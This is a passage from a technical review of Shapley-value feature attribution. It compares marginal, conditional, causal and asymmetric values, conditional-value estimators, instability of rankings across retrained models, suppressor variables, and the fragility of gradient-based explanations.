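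For f = x₁ this is harmless, because x₂ has no effect anywhere. But training constrains a model's predictions only where there are data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 equally often. Model A computes x₁, and model B computes 6x₁ − 5x₂. They give identical predictions on every real row, so no test on real data can tell them apart. At (1, 1), the marginal values are (0.5, 0) for A and (3, −2.5) for B, while the conditional values are (0.25, 0.25) for both.

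Marginal values reflect B's large coefficients, which will matter if the two features ever stop occurring together. A developer therefore has good reason to look at these values, but they are a poor basis for telling a customer that x₂ counted heavily against her, when every customer with x₁ = 1 also has x₂ = 1.

Engineered features make impossible inputs almost unavoidable. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) gives the example of a model with three features, where x₃ = x₁ × x₂. Fixing x₁ and x₂ while drawing x₃ from the background data almost always breaks the equation.

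*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) measured how often attribution methods evaluate a model on impossible inputs and how this can change the feature ranking. In its loan test, age determines life stage (young, middle or older), and approval depends only on whether the applicant is over 50. The researchers then added a term to the model that takes effect only for impossible pairs, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" stage, so it never changes a real prediction. With KernelSHAP, 31.8% of coalitions led to impossible pairs, and life stage overtook age as the top feature more often as the added term grew. A conditional estimator reduced the share of impossible pairs to 4.8%. The paper's own method, also called RelShap, allows only combinations that satisfy the known rules, so it produced no impossible pairs and always ranked age first.

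The hidden term was artificial, so the test shows that the error is possible, not that it is common. On nine other datasets, most of them real, standard estimators violated at least one rule of this kind in 64% to 74% of coalitions on average. Enforcing the rules changed about one of the top three features (a Jaccard distance of 0.452). However, Lee and colleagues expected random changes in ranking to produce a range of distances whose midpoint was only 0.057 lower. Impossible inputs are therefore very common, but their typical effect on feature rankings looks modest. Such inputs also allow deliberate deception, because a developer can choose how a model behaves where there are no real data.

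### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues use two experiments to argue that both versions are legitimate and that the choice between them depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or the data.

The first experiment used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a logistic regression that predicted default. It ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their average values one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is the change from setting it to its average. The experiment also held every other feature fixed, which a real applicant may not be able to do. Still, it illustrates that changing a feature the model ignores cannot help an applicant get a loan.

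The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from each correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped.

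However, a simpler approach did about as well, using marginal values with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. When the goal is to learn about the data, changing the model may therefore be better than changing the attribution method.

Michiels and colleagues dispute the label "true to the data" because conditional values still describe a fitted model and miss any relationship that the model missed. They propose splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part due to dependence. In the f = x₁ example, the 0.55 for x₁ is entirely direct and the 0.45 for x₂ is entirely due to dependence, which shows that the model does not use x₂. But the direct parts, (0.55, 0), differ from the marginal values, (1, 0), and do not add up to the output.

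Kumar and colleagues reject both marginal and conditional values as general-purpose explanations. Marginal values depend on how the model extrapolates. Conditional values require up to 2^d distributions for d features, which the model does not supply, and they change depending on which columns count as features. Some of the objections apply even when features are independent. For example, if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value.

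These objections are correct, but which ones matter depends on the purpose. Extrapolation matters little to a developer who wants to check the formula a program runs, and crediting unused features is not a problem if the question is which facts were informative about the prediction. Gnasso (2026) similarly argues in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that the two versions estimate different quantities and that neither is better in general.

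### Estimating conditional values

Conditional values need an estimate of v(S) for every coalition S. One approach draws the missing features from an estimated distribution and averages the model's outputs. The other regresses the model's output directly on the known features. Regression works because the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is the conditional average, which is v(S). In the running example, regressing the output x₁ on x₂ gives 0.9 × x₂, so v({2}) = 0.9.

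| Estimator | How it obtains v(S) | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Averages over training rows, with more weight on rows that resemble the input in the known features | Few rows are similar when many features are known |
| Gaussian | Fits a multivariate normal distribution, which gives the conditional distributions by formula | Unsuitable for skewed or categorical data |
| Gaussian copula | Converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, uses the Gaussian formula and converts back | Still assumes Gaussian-type dependence |
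| Conditional inference trees | Fits a tree that predicts the missing features from the known ones, then samples training rows from the matching leaf | One tree per coalition |
| Variational autoencoder | Trains one neural network to fill in any set of missing features | Slow to train |
| Separate regression | Fits one regression per coalition | Many regressions |
| Shared regression | Fits one regression for all coalitions, with markers for the known features | Often less accurate |

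For two standard normal features with correlation ρ, the Gaussian formula gives x₁ a mean of ρx₂ and a variance of 1 − ρ² when x₂ is known. With ρ = 0.9 and x₂ = 1, the mean is 0.9 and the variance is 0.19.

Tabular foundation models make separate regression more practical. Olsen and Christensen (2026) tested one such model, TabPFN, in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. TabPFN is a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a whole training table as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training. To estimate v(S), one gives it the columns in S and the outputs of the model being explained.

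The true conditional values are unknown for real data, so researchers compare estimators with a measure called MSEᵥ. It averages the squared difference between the model's output and the estimate of v(S) over many inputs and coalitions. Lower scores are better. In the running example with only x₂ known, the correct rule 0.9 × x₂ scores 0.19, while always answering 0 scores 1. Even a perfect estimator does not reach zero, and for real data the lowest possible score is unknown. MSEᵥ can therefore rank estimators, but it can't show how far the best one is from the truth. It also doesn't test how well an estimator approximates marginal values.

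### Accuracy and run time

Olsen and Christensen compared TabPFN with earlier estimators on five real prediction problems with 7 to 14 features. Separate regression with TabPFN had the lowest MSEᵥ on three of them. On one, which predicts the age of abalone from eight features, it improved on the previous best score by 3.3% and cut the run time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. Part of that speed-up comes from hardware, because the earlier method ran on a CPU and TabPFN on a GPU.

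TabPFN did worse on the other two problems, where the models being explained were tree ensembles, whose output changes in jumps. Olsen and Christensen describe the gap as slight, but TabPFN's best score on the wine data was 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separate regression with random forests. They recommend choosing a regression method that resembles the model being explained, so a tree-based method for a tree-based model and a smooth method for a smooth one. On the 14-feature census problem, TabPFN took three days to explain 162 predictions, which is still slow but much faster than the 35 days the tree-based alternative needed.

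In simulations with eight normally distributed features, estimators that assume a normal distribution were the most accurate, as expected, but they became notably worse when the data followed a skewed distribution. TabPFN was the best of the regression methods. By default, it averages eight slightly different runs for each coalition. Using a single run cut the total time from 210 to 64 seconds with no meaningful loss of accuracy. A shortcut that gave TabPFN the full table and marked unknown features as missing performed poorly, probably because TabPFN's training data rarely had whole columns missing.

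Linear regression is much faster. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (Aanes, 2026) fits the regressions for all coalitions jointly. This matched the accuracy of *shapr*'s one-at-a-time linear regressions and cut computing time from hours to minutes or seconds. In one case it fitted over two million regressions within minutes. But the method is still only as accurate as linear regression, and in Olsen and Christensen's simulations the simpler regressions were less accurate than TabPFN because they missed nonlinear interactions.

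### What estimation error does to the attributions

If the software estimates the correlation in the running example as 0.8 instead of 0.9, v({2}) becomes 0.8 and the attributions change from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.60, 0.40). Feature 1 gains half of the error in v({2}), and feature 2 loses the same amount. The attributions still sum to 1, so a completeness check cannot detect the error.

Sampling noise can also produce a nonzero attribution for a feature that should get zero under either version. If x₁ and x₂ are independent, a correlation estimated from 100 rows has a standard error of 0.1, so x₂ typically gets an attribution of about 0.05, positive or negative.

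Lee and colleagues' loan test is a more serious example. With exact conditional values, life stage could tie with age in this test but never rank above it. The conditional estimator still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants, which must be due to ties or estimation error.

Errors for different coalitions can partly cancel in the Shapley formula, but Jullum and colleagues cite a large simulation study in which estimators with a lower MSEᵥ also tended to produce more accurate Shapley values, so MSEᵥ is a reasonable guide. For importance over a whole dataset, Gnasso proves a bound on the error from assuming the wrong kind of dependence. The bound grows with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the assumed dependence is from the true one. It is small when the assumed dependence is nearly right, but users rarely know the true dependence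 well enough to calculate it.

### Causal and asymmetric values

Michiels and colleagues also describe a hospital whose model predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone. They suggest that a patient's obesity should get some credit, since losing weight could lower her heart rate. Conditional values cannot be used to check this causal claim, because obesity would get the same credit if a gene caused both the obesity and the high heart rate, and losing weight did not lower her heart rate.

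Causal Shapley values address this by changing the value function again. Heskes and colleagues define v(S) as the model's average output if someone intervened in the real world to set the features in S to their actual values, which could change other features too. A feature then gets credit for its direct effect on the model's output and for its effect through other features.

Asymmetric Shapley values, from Frye and colleagues, change the averaging instead. They use only the orders in which causes arrive before their effects, so the root cause gets the credit for everything it brings about. They can use either conditional or causal value functions. For f = x₁ at (1, 1), again with a correlation of 0.9, the results depend on why the features are correlated:

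| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ causes x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| x₁ causes x₂ | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Something else causes both | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (1, 0) |
| Each affects the other | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.55, 0.45) |

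Heskes and colleagues applied these methods to a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted about 6,100 rentals for a day in October and 6,200 for a day in December, both at around 13°C. Marginal values explained the two predictions almost identically, mainly by temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and mild for December. Asymmetric values emphasized mainly the season, while causal values credited both season and temperature.

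The table also shows how much these methods depend on the causal assumptions. An analyst who has the direction wrong can report 0.9 for a feature that should get 0. Asymmetric values are especially sensitive. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes". When the output is 1, each feature gets ¼. If the analyst declares that the first feature precedes the second, even with no actual effect between them, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½, while the causal values stay at ¼.

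An analyst can compute causal values without a complete causal diagram by putting the features into ordered groups and stating, for each group, whether its members affect each other or share an outside cause. If nobody can defend these assumptions, causal values add little beyond making the analysis look rigorous.

### Grouping correlated features

Often there is no need to split credit among correlated features. One can treat several columns as a single feature that is either known or unknown, and *shapr* has an option for this. In the running example, the group {x₁, x₂} gets an attribution of 1 under both versions. If the groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional values always agree, because knowing one group gives no information about another.

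Grouping also solves a problem with duplicates that Kumar and colleagues point out. The earlier lender requires both an income check and an identity check, and all four combinations of results are again equally common. If an applicant passes both, each check gets 3/8. If the database stores the identity result in two identical columns and the explanation includes both, the conditional values become 5/12 for income and 1/6 for each identity column. Income has gained credit and identity's total has fallen from 3/8 to 1/3, although no fact about the applicant has changed. Grouping the two identity columns returns both checks to 3/8.

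Grouping features also reduces computation, because ten groups form only 1,024 coalitions, however many features they contain. However, the explanation no longer distinguishes between the members of a group. This matters little when the members are two measures of the same debt, but a lot when a group combines a legitimate feature with a protected one. Real groups are seldom fully independent, so grouping usually reduces the difference between the two versions but doesn't eliminate it.

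### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP's interventional mode computes marginal values from background data. Its other mode, path-dependent, needs no background data. When a tree splits on an unknown feature in this mode, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the number of training rows that went down it.

The path-dependent mode is meant to approximate conditional values, but Jullum and colleagues warn that it is often severely biased. The small tree from the earlier TreeSHAP example shows why. It predicts 0.8 for incomes of at least $30,000. For lower incomes, it predicts 0.2 after two or more missed payments and 0.6 otherwise. Suppose that 60 of 100 training applicants have the higher income and 40 have the lower, and that 5 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 missed two or more payments. The applicant whose prediction is being explained has a low income and three missed payments.

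| Version | v({income}) | v({missed payments}) | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.50 | 0.56 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.40 | 0.32 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Path-dependent | 0.40 | 0.56 | −0.30 | −0.14 |

When only income is known, the path-dependent mode is correct because it uses the payment records of low-income applicants. When only missed payments are known, it still gives the high-income branch 60% of the weight, although only 5 of the 25 applicants with that many missed payments have high incomes. It therefore ranks income first, while the exact conditional values rank missed payments first. The mode also gives no credit to features that the trees never use, as Kumar and colleagues note, so it cannot reveal proxies as exact conditional values can.

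The mode depends on a setting that is easy to overlook. According to SHAP's documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The newest version in SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) is 0.52.0, from May 2026. Another Python library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent mode. Two analysts using default settings can therefore get different attributions for the same trees.

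### A decision procedure

1. Group columns that duplicate or determine each other, unless the reader needs to tell them apart.
2. Check how strongly the remaining features or groups depend on each other. If they are close to independent, use marginal values, since the two versions will nearly agree and marginal values are easier to compute.
3. If dependence remains, choose by the question:
   - For what the model computes from its inputs, including whether it uses a particular feature, use marginal values.
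   - For which facts were informative about the prediction among real cases, use conditional values.
   - For the effects of real-world changes on the prediction, use causal values, but only with a causal order that someone can defend.
   - For a discovery about the world, consider a model that shares weight among correlated features, and treat the attributions as leads to test.
4. For marginal values of tree models, select the interventional mode explicitly and supply background data. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. Then count how often the calculation combines features in impossible ways, and recompute a few explanations without those combinations. If the main features change, report groups or switch to conditional values.
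5. For conditional values, try at least two estimators and keep the one with the lower MSEᵥ. A Gaussian or copula estimator is a sensible start for continuous features, separate regression with TabPFN for smooth models, and tree-based regression for tree ensembles.
6. Compute both marginal and conditional values for a few dozen predictions. If they disagree about the main features, tell readers which version they are looking at, and do not present its top feature as *the* reason for the prediction.

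## Redundant features, suppressor variables and retrained models

A value function determines how to explain one particular model. But many different models often fit the same training data about equally well, and their attributions can differ. An attribution can therefore describe its own model accurately and still mislead someone who reads it as a fact about the world.

### Models that agree on the data

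Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every row, perhaps because two departments of a bank record the same debt. For any number c, the model (1 − c)x₁ + cx₂ makes the same predictions on real data. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), its marginal Shapley values are (1 − c, c). A model with c = 0.2 gets (0.8, 0.2), and one with c = 0.8 gets (0.2, 0.8). Each list is faithful to its model, but neither is evidence that one record of the debt matters more than the other. The data can't determine c, so c depends on the training procedure.

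Nearly duplicate features cause a similar problem. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the predictions of the models with c = 0 and c = 1 also have a correlation of 0.9, and noise in the outcome can easily hide which model is better. Researchers call the set of models whose error is below a chosen limit the *Rashomon set*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* points out that advice to applicants can also vary within this set, because another equally good model may require different changes for approval.

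Conditional values reduce the problem because they split the credit equally between exact duplicates for every c. If the features are instead standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values at (1, 1) are (0.55 − 0.1c, 0.45 + 0.1c). As c rises from 0 to 1, the conditional value of x₁ falls from 0.55 to 0.45, while its marginal value falls from 1 to 0. However, the order of the two features still reverses at c = 0.5.

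### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features over a whole dataset, such as those based on average absolute SHAP values. They consider three requirements:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j a higher score than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
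- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. (This has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the prediction.)

No ranking can meet all three if two of the models order some pair of features differently. Suppose model A scores feature j higher than feature k, and model B does the opposite. A complete ranking has to place one above the other, say j above k. Because the ranking is stable, it also places j above k for model B, so it isn't faithful to model B. If it places k above j instead, it isn't faithful to model A.

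Such pairs of models exist whenever two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the features inside a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the reverse ranking, as with c = 0.2 and c = 0.8.

Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in the proof-checking language Lean, so its correctness is not in doubt. But the conclusion follows almost directly from the premise, since a single ranking can't match two models that rank features differently. It also doesn't concern someone describing one deployed model, whose ranking needn't match any other model's. The practical question is how often retraining reverses a ranking, and by how much.

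### Unequal credit in boosted trees

Gradient boosting fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left. If the first tree happens to split on x₁, it also uses up most of the information that x₁ shares with x₂. Once x₁ is known, only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance of x₂ remains, where ρ is their correlation. Caraker and colleagues assume that later splits, and therefore attributions, follow the same proportions. The feature that came first then gets

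1/(1 − ρ²)

times as much credit as the other. At ρ = 0.9 this is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, even if the two features are equally useful.

The measured imbalance is much smaller than the formula predicts. The table compares the formula's prediction with how many times more often XGBoost, a popular boosting library, split on the favoured feature.

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
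| Trees of depth 1 | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees of depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
| Trees of depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The formula assumes that a tree extracts all the information in a feature. A tree with a single split only separates high values from low ones, which captures 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Replacing ρ² with 0.64ρ² gives a ratio of 2.1 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. The corrected formula doesn't fit deeper trees well. At depth 3 the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, and at depth 10 it is above 2 even at ρ = 0.3. The figure of 5.3 is therefore better treated as an upper-end estimate than as a prediction for a typical model.

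Other types of model behave differently in theory. The ratio is infinite for a lasso, because the dropped features get no credit. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the credit evens out as the number of trees grows.

### How often retraining reverses a ranking

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements. Two of its 30 features, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Pairs of models disagreed about which of the two was more important 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They disagreed only 2% of the time about mean area and mean concave points, which have a correlation of 0.82, because one was clearly more important than the other. A reversal requires both a strong correlation and similar importance. All rankings were stable on a set of Lending Club loans with three correlated pairs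 of features.

Their broader survey covered 77 public datasets, with 20 XGBoost models trained on each. They classed a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, three or more models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

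This is good evidence that unstable pairs are common, but the paper overstates it when it says that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets. The survey counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking. Caraker and colleagues also call 68% conservative, since 20 models can easily miss a borderline pair. But a sample of 20 can also make a pair look less stable than it is. A pair that only 5% of models would reverse still has a 7.5% chance of being counted as unstable, and a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs has hundreds of opportunities for this kind of error.

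*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) proposes separate random seeds for training and for SHAP's sampling, to distinguish differences between retrained models from sampling noise. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) avoids sampling noise by using logistic regression, for which SHAP always returns the same values for the same model. As a control on the tumour data, Caraker and colleagues reran KernelSHAP on one neural network with new background rows, and 11% of the 435 feature pairs were unstable. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from differences between the networks.

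Some of the variation in their main experiment came from how the data was split, rather than from either source. Each of the 50 XGBoost models had its own split into training and test data, and 37% of pairs were unstable. When all the models used the same split, the figure fell to 23%.

### What retraining does to a single explanation

The theorem is about dataset-wide rankings, but a rejected applicant gets an explanation of one prediction. Caraker and colleagues argue that such explanations are, on average, at least as unstable as the rankings. Part of their argument is sound. An average varies less than the numbers that go into it, so attributions for single predictions vary across models, on average, at least as much as the dataset-wide score does.

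Retraining can reverse the order of two features in a dataset-wide ranking without reversing it in any individual explanation, because the gap between the features can be much larger in each row than in the average. Suppose half the rows are (3, 1) and half are (1, 3), the baseline is zero, and training can produce either 1.02x₁ + x₂ or x₁ + 1.02x₂. The average attributions are (2.04, 2.00) for the first model and (2.00, 2.04) for the second, so the dataset-wide ranking reverses. But both models rank x₁ first in every (3, 1) row and x₂ first in every (1, 3) row. An unstable dataset-wide ranking is therefore a reason to check individual explanations, but it doesn't prove that they are unstable.

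The paper's direct evidence on single predictions is a simulation of 10,000 loan applications. Five correlated features, including salary and bonus, described the applicant's income, and three others were uncorrelated. For 43.2% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation. The top reason most often switched between salary and bonus. Many applicants would find that difference minor, but a letter that named the wrong one could still lead someone to fix the wrong thing.

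In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on simulated data in which the outcome depended on x₁ and x₂ in exactly the same way, more weakly on x₃, and not at all on x₄. All five were accurate, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 for an outcome whose standard deviation was 4.91. At an input where all four features had the same value, x₂ received more credit than x₁ in four networks and less in the fifth. The fifth had the second-lowest error, so there was no good reason to dismiss it.

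### Averages, ties and partial orders

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose, called DASH, is to train M models with different seeds, average each feature's score and report a tie when two averages are too close to separate. For each pair of features, one computes

Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

and reports a tie if Z is below 1.96. For example, suppose income is ahead of debt by 0.02 on average over 25 models, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z = 0.02/(0.10/5) = 1, so the two are tied.

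In simulated data with groups of features correlated at 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling a single model's explanations left the rate at 18.8%, because resampling only reduces sampling noise.

Ranking two features reliably takes many more models when their average attributions are close. To keep the error rate for a pair at 5%, the number of models averaged, M, has to be about 2.71 × (standard deviation/average difference)². For the perimeter and area of tumours, the average difference is 0.15 standard deviations, so M has to be about 120. With averages over 25 models, the order of these two features still reversed 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50, probably because it had only 50 models in total and so only one possible average.

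A tie also doesn't prove that two features are equally important. With five models it may only mean that five were too few.

Averaging attributions without a rule for ties can be misleading. In Laberge and colleagues' example, averaging the five networks gave x₂ an attribution of 4.65 and x₁ 3.90, although the two features play identical roles. Laberge and colleagues instead keep only the comparisons that hold in every sufficiently accurate model. For the five networks, this gives a *partial order* that puts x₁ and x₂ above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, but leaves x₁ and x₂ unordered. This is more cautious than averaging, since one model with a different ordering is enough to remove a comparison. The result also depends on how much error the user tolerates. If the limit is too high, poor models are included and few comparisons may remain.

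These remedies describe what a training procedure tends to produce, which is usually what a scientist looking for predictors wants, but they may be wrong about the model in use. If a bank's deployed model has c = 0.2, an average of (0.5, 0.5) over retrained models misstates how that model computed its score. The applicant needs the deployed model's own attributions, or the total for both records of the debt. That total is (1 − c) + c = 1 for every model in the family, so grouping the two records makes the explanation independent of which model training happened to produce.

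### Suppressor variables

A feature that predicts the outcome well can receive little or no attribution when other features carry the same information. The opposite error is to give attribution to a *suppressor variable*, a feature unrelated to the outcome that helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

Suppose the outcome y and a disturbance d are independent standard normal variables. One instrument records x₁ = y + d, and another records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Since x₂ is independent of y, it cannot help predict y on its own. With both features, the model f = x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly. Without x₂, the best prediction is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5.

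At (1.5, 0.5) the prediction is 1. The marginal Shapley values are (1.5, −0.5), since the model is linear and both features average zero. The expected output is 0.75 given only x₁ = 1.5 and 0 given only x₂, so the conditional Shapley values are ½(0.75 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.875 for x₁ and ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.75) = 0.125 for x₂. Both versions give x₂ a nonzero attribution, but with opposite signs.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees a large attribution for age could wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor or that the model is faulty.

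### Which methods credit suppressors

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out the scores that common methods give in a similar problem with two features and two classes. For f = x₁ − x₂, the main methods give the following scores. The first four rows are for the input (1.5, 0.5), and the others are for the whole dataset.

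| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern: covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM: how much the average output varies with the feature | 0.71 | 0 |

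LIME and counterfactual explanations also involve the suppressor, whose weight in the model can be large. In the two-class problem, the ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's weight is |r| × s₁/s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor, and r is the correlation between the two noise terms. In one of the paper's settings, with r = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is 1.01, so the suppressor has slightly more weight than the informative feature. In other settings the ratio is more than 2. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't reliably remove suppressors.

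The Shapley value of x₂ can also be zero if the value function measures explained variation in the outcome and keeps the weights of the full model. Refitting the model for each set of features instead gives Shapley values of 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, because x₁ alone explains half of the variation and both together explain all of it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested more methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right corners, which made the upper right pixels suppressors. The researchers generated 100 datasets at each of several signal strengths, trained linear classifiers, and measured how well each method's scores separated class-related pixels from the others.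 On their scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two neural-network versions of Pattern came close to 1. Permutation importance and relevance propagation rated the upper right corner, which held only the disturbance, as more important than the lower left, which held only the signal.

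The test defines the correct answer by association with the class, so it favours methods that measure association. The best-scoring methods also have a weakness in explaining single predictions. The maps from the two neural-network methods looked much the same for an individual image as for the whole dataset and barely resembled the image. All the data were linear, and Wilming and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice.

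### Does the model use a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues conclude that the field lacks a definition of what its methods should find. They argue that LIME, for instance, has no separate standard of correctness, because whatever features the algorithm returns count as the important ones. They want developers to start from what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and then design a method and test it on data with known answers.

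They also propose a minimum condition, the *statistical association property*, which requires a method to give nonzero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. Many popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP, don't satisfy it, whereas Pattern does in linear examples like the one above. Haufe and colleagues regard the condition as necessary for checking a model against expert knowledge, for scientific discovery and for choosing interventions.

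One reply is that crediting x₂ is faithful because the model does use it. If the second instrument fails and returns 0 instead of 0.5, the prediction rises from 1 to 1.5. An engineer relying on a method that gave x₂ zero attribution would not know that the instrument affected the prediction. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and Wilming and colleagues accept that finding them can help with debugging.

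The model uses x₂ in the sense that changing the x₂ field alone changes the output. But if the disturbance itself changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. This distinction matters when x₂ is a protected characteristic. The output of f = x₁ − x₂ is unrelated to x₂, because the model uses x₂ only to remove its influence. If an auditor sees the faithful attribution of −0.5 and orders the lender to drop x₂, the result is a more biased model, because the best remaining model is x₁/2, whose output has a correlation of 0.71 with the protected characteristic.

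The reply therefore answers the charge that these methods are wrong about the model, but not the demand for formal definitions. "The output changes when this input changes and the others stay fixed" is also a formal definition, and a method's users need to know that its scores reflect this definition.

The association condition is too strict as a general definition of importance. Suppose the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. Neither feature alone is associated with the outcome, so the condition would require a score of zero for both, although together they determine the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition needs more work for cases like this, where features are informative only in combination.

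An analyst can compute the attributions and separately test each feature's association with the outcome. A feature with a large attribution but no association may be a suppressor, or it may matter only in combination with others. Its relationship to the other features helps distinguish these cases. A suppressor must be statistically related to a feature that carries information about the outcome, as x₂ is to x₁, whereas the two yes/no features are independent of each other.

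## Small input changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction

Retraining can change an attribution because it produces a different model. An attribution can also change a great deal when the model stays the same and the input barely moves. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000x₂).

At x₂ = 0 the gradient is (1, 10). Moving x₂ to 0.0016 changes the output by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes about (1, −0.3), so x₂ goes from ten times as influential as x₁ to about a third as influential. At x₂ = 0.00314 the output is back to its original value and the gradient is (1, −10).

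The sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope can reach 10, which is its height (0.01) times its frequency (1,000). With a tenth of the height and a thousand times the frequency, it would move the output by at most 0.001, and its slope could reach 1,000.

Integrated Gradients averages slopes, so it can be unstable too. Take f = 0.01 × sin(1000(x₁ − x₂)) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line to (1, 1), x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the slopes stay at 10 and −10, so the attributions are (10, −10). At (1, 1.00314), the output is still about 0, but the attributions are about (0, 0). Shapley values are safer because they average differences between outputs. With a fixed baseline, no Shapley value can change by more than twice the largest change in any coalition's output. This protection requires the outputs to be stable for off-manifold mixtures of input and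 baseline, as well as for the input itself.

### Curvature

How fast a gradient changes depends on the model's *curvature*, which its second derivatives measure. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) approximates the change in the gradient after a small step δ as Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. For a linear model, H is zero, so the gradient is the same everywhere. In the first example, the second derivative for x₂ reaches 10,000, so a step of 0.0016 could change the slope by up to 16.

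Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a bound for inputs that have exactly the same output:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀) ≤ β × C × d(p, p₀).

- **p and p₀** are the two inputs. All inputs with their output form a surface, or a curve if there are only two features.
- **h** is the gradient rescaled to length 1. The left-hand side therefore measures a change of direction and can never exceed 2.
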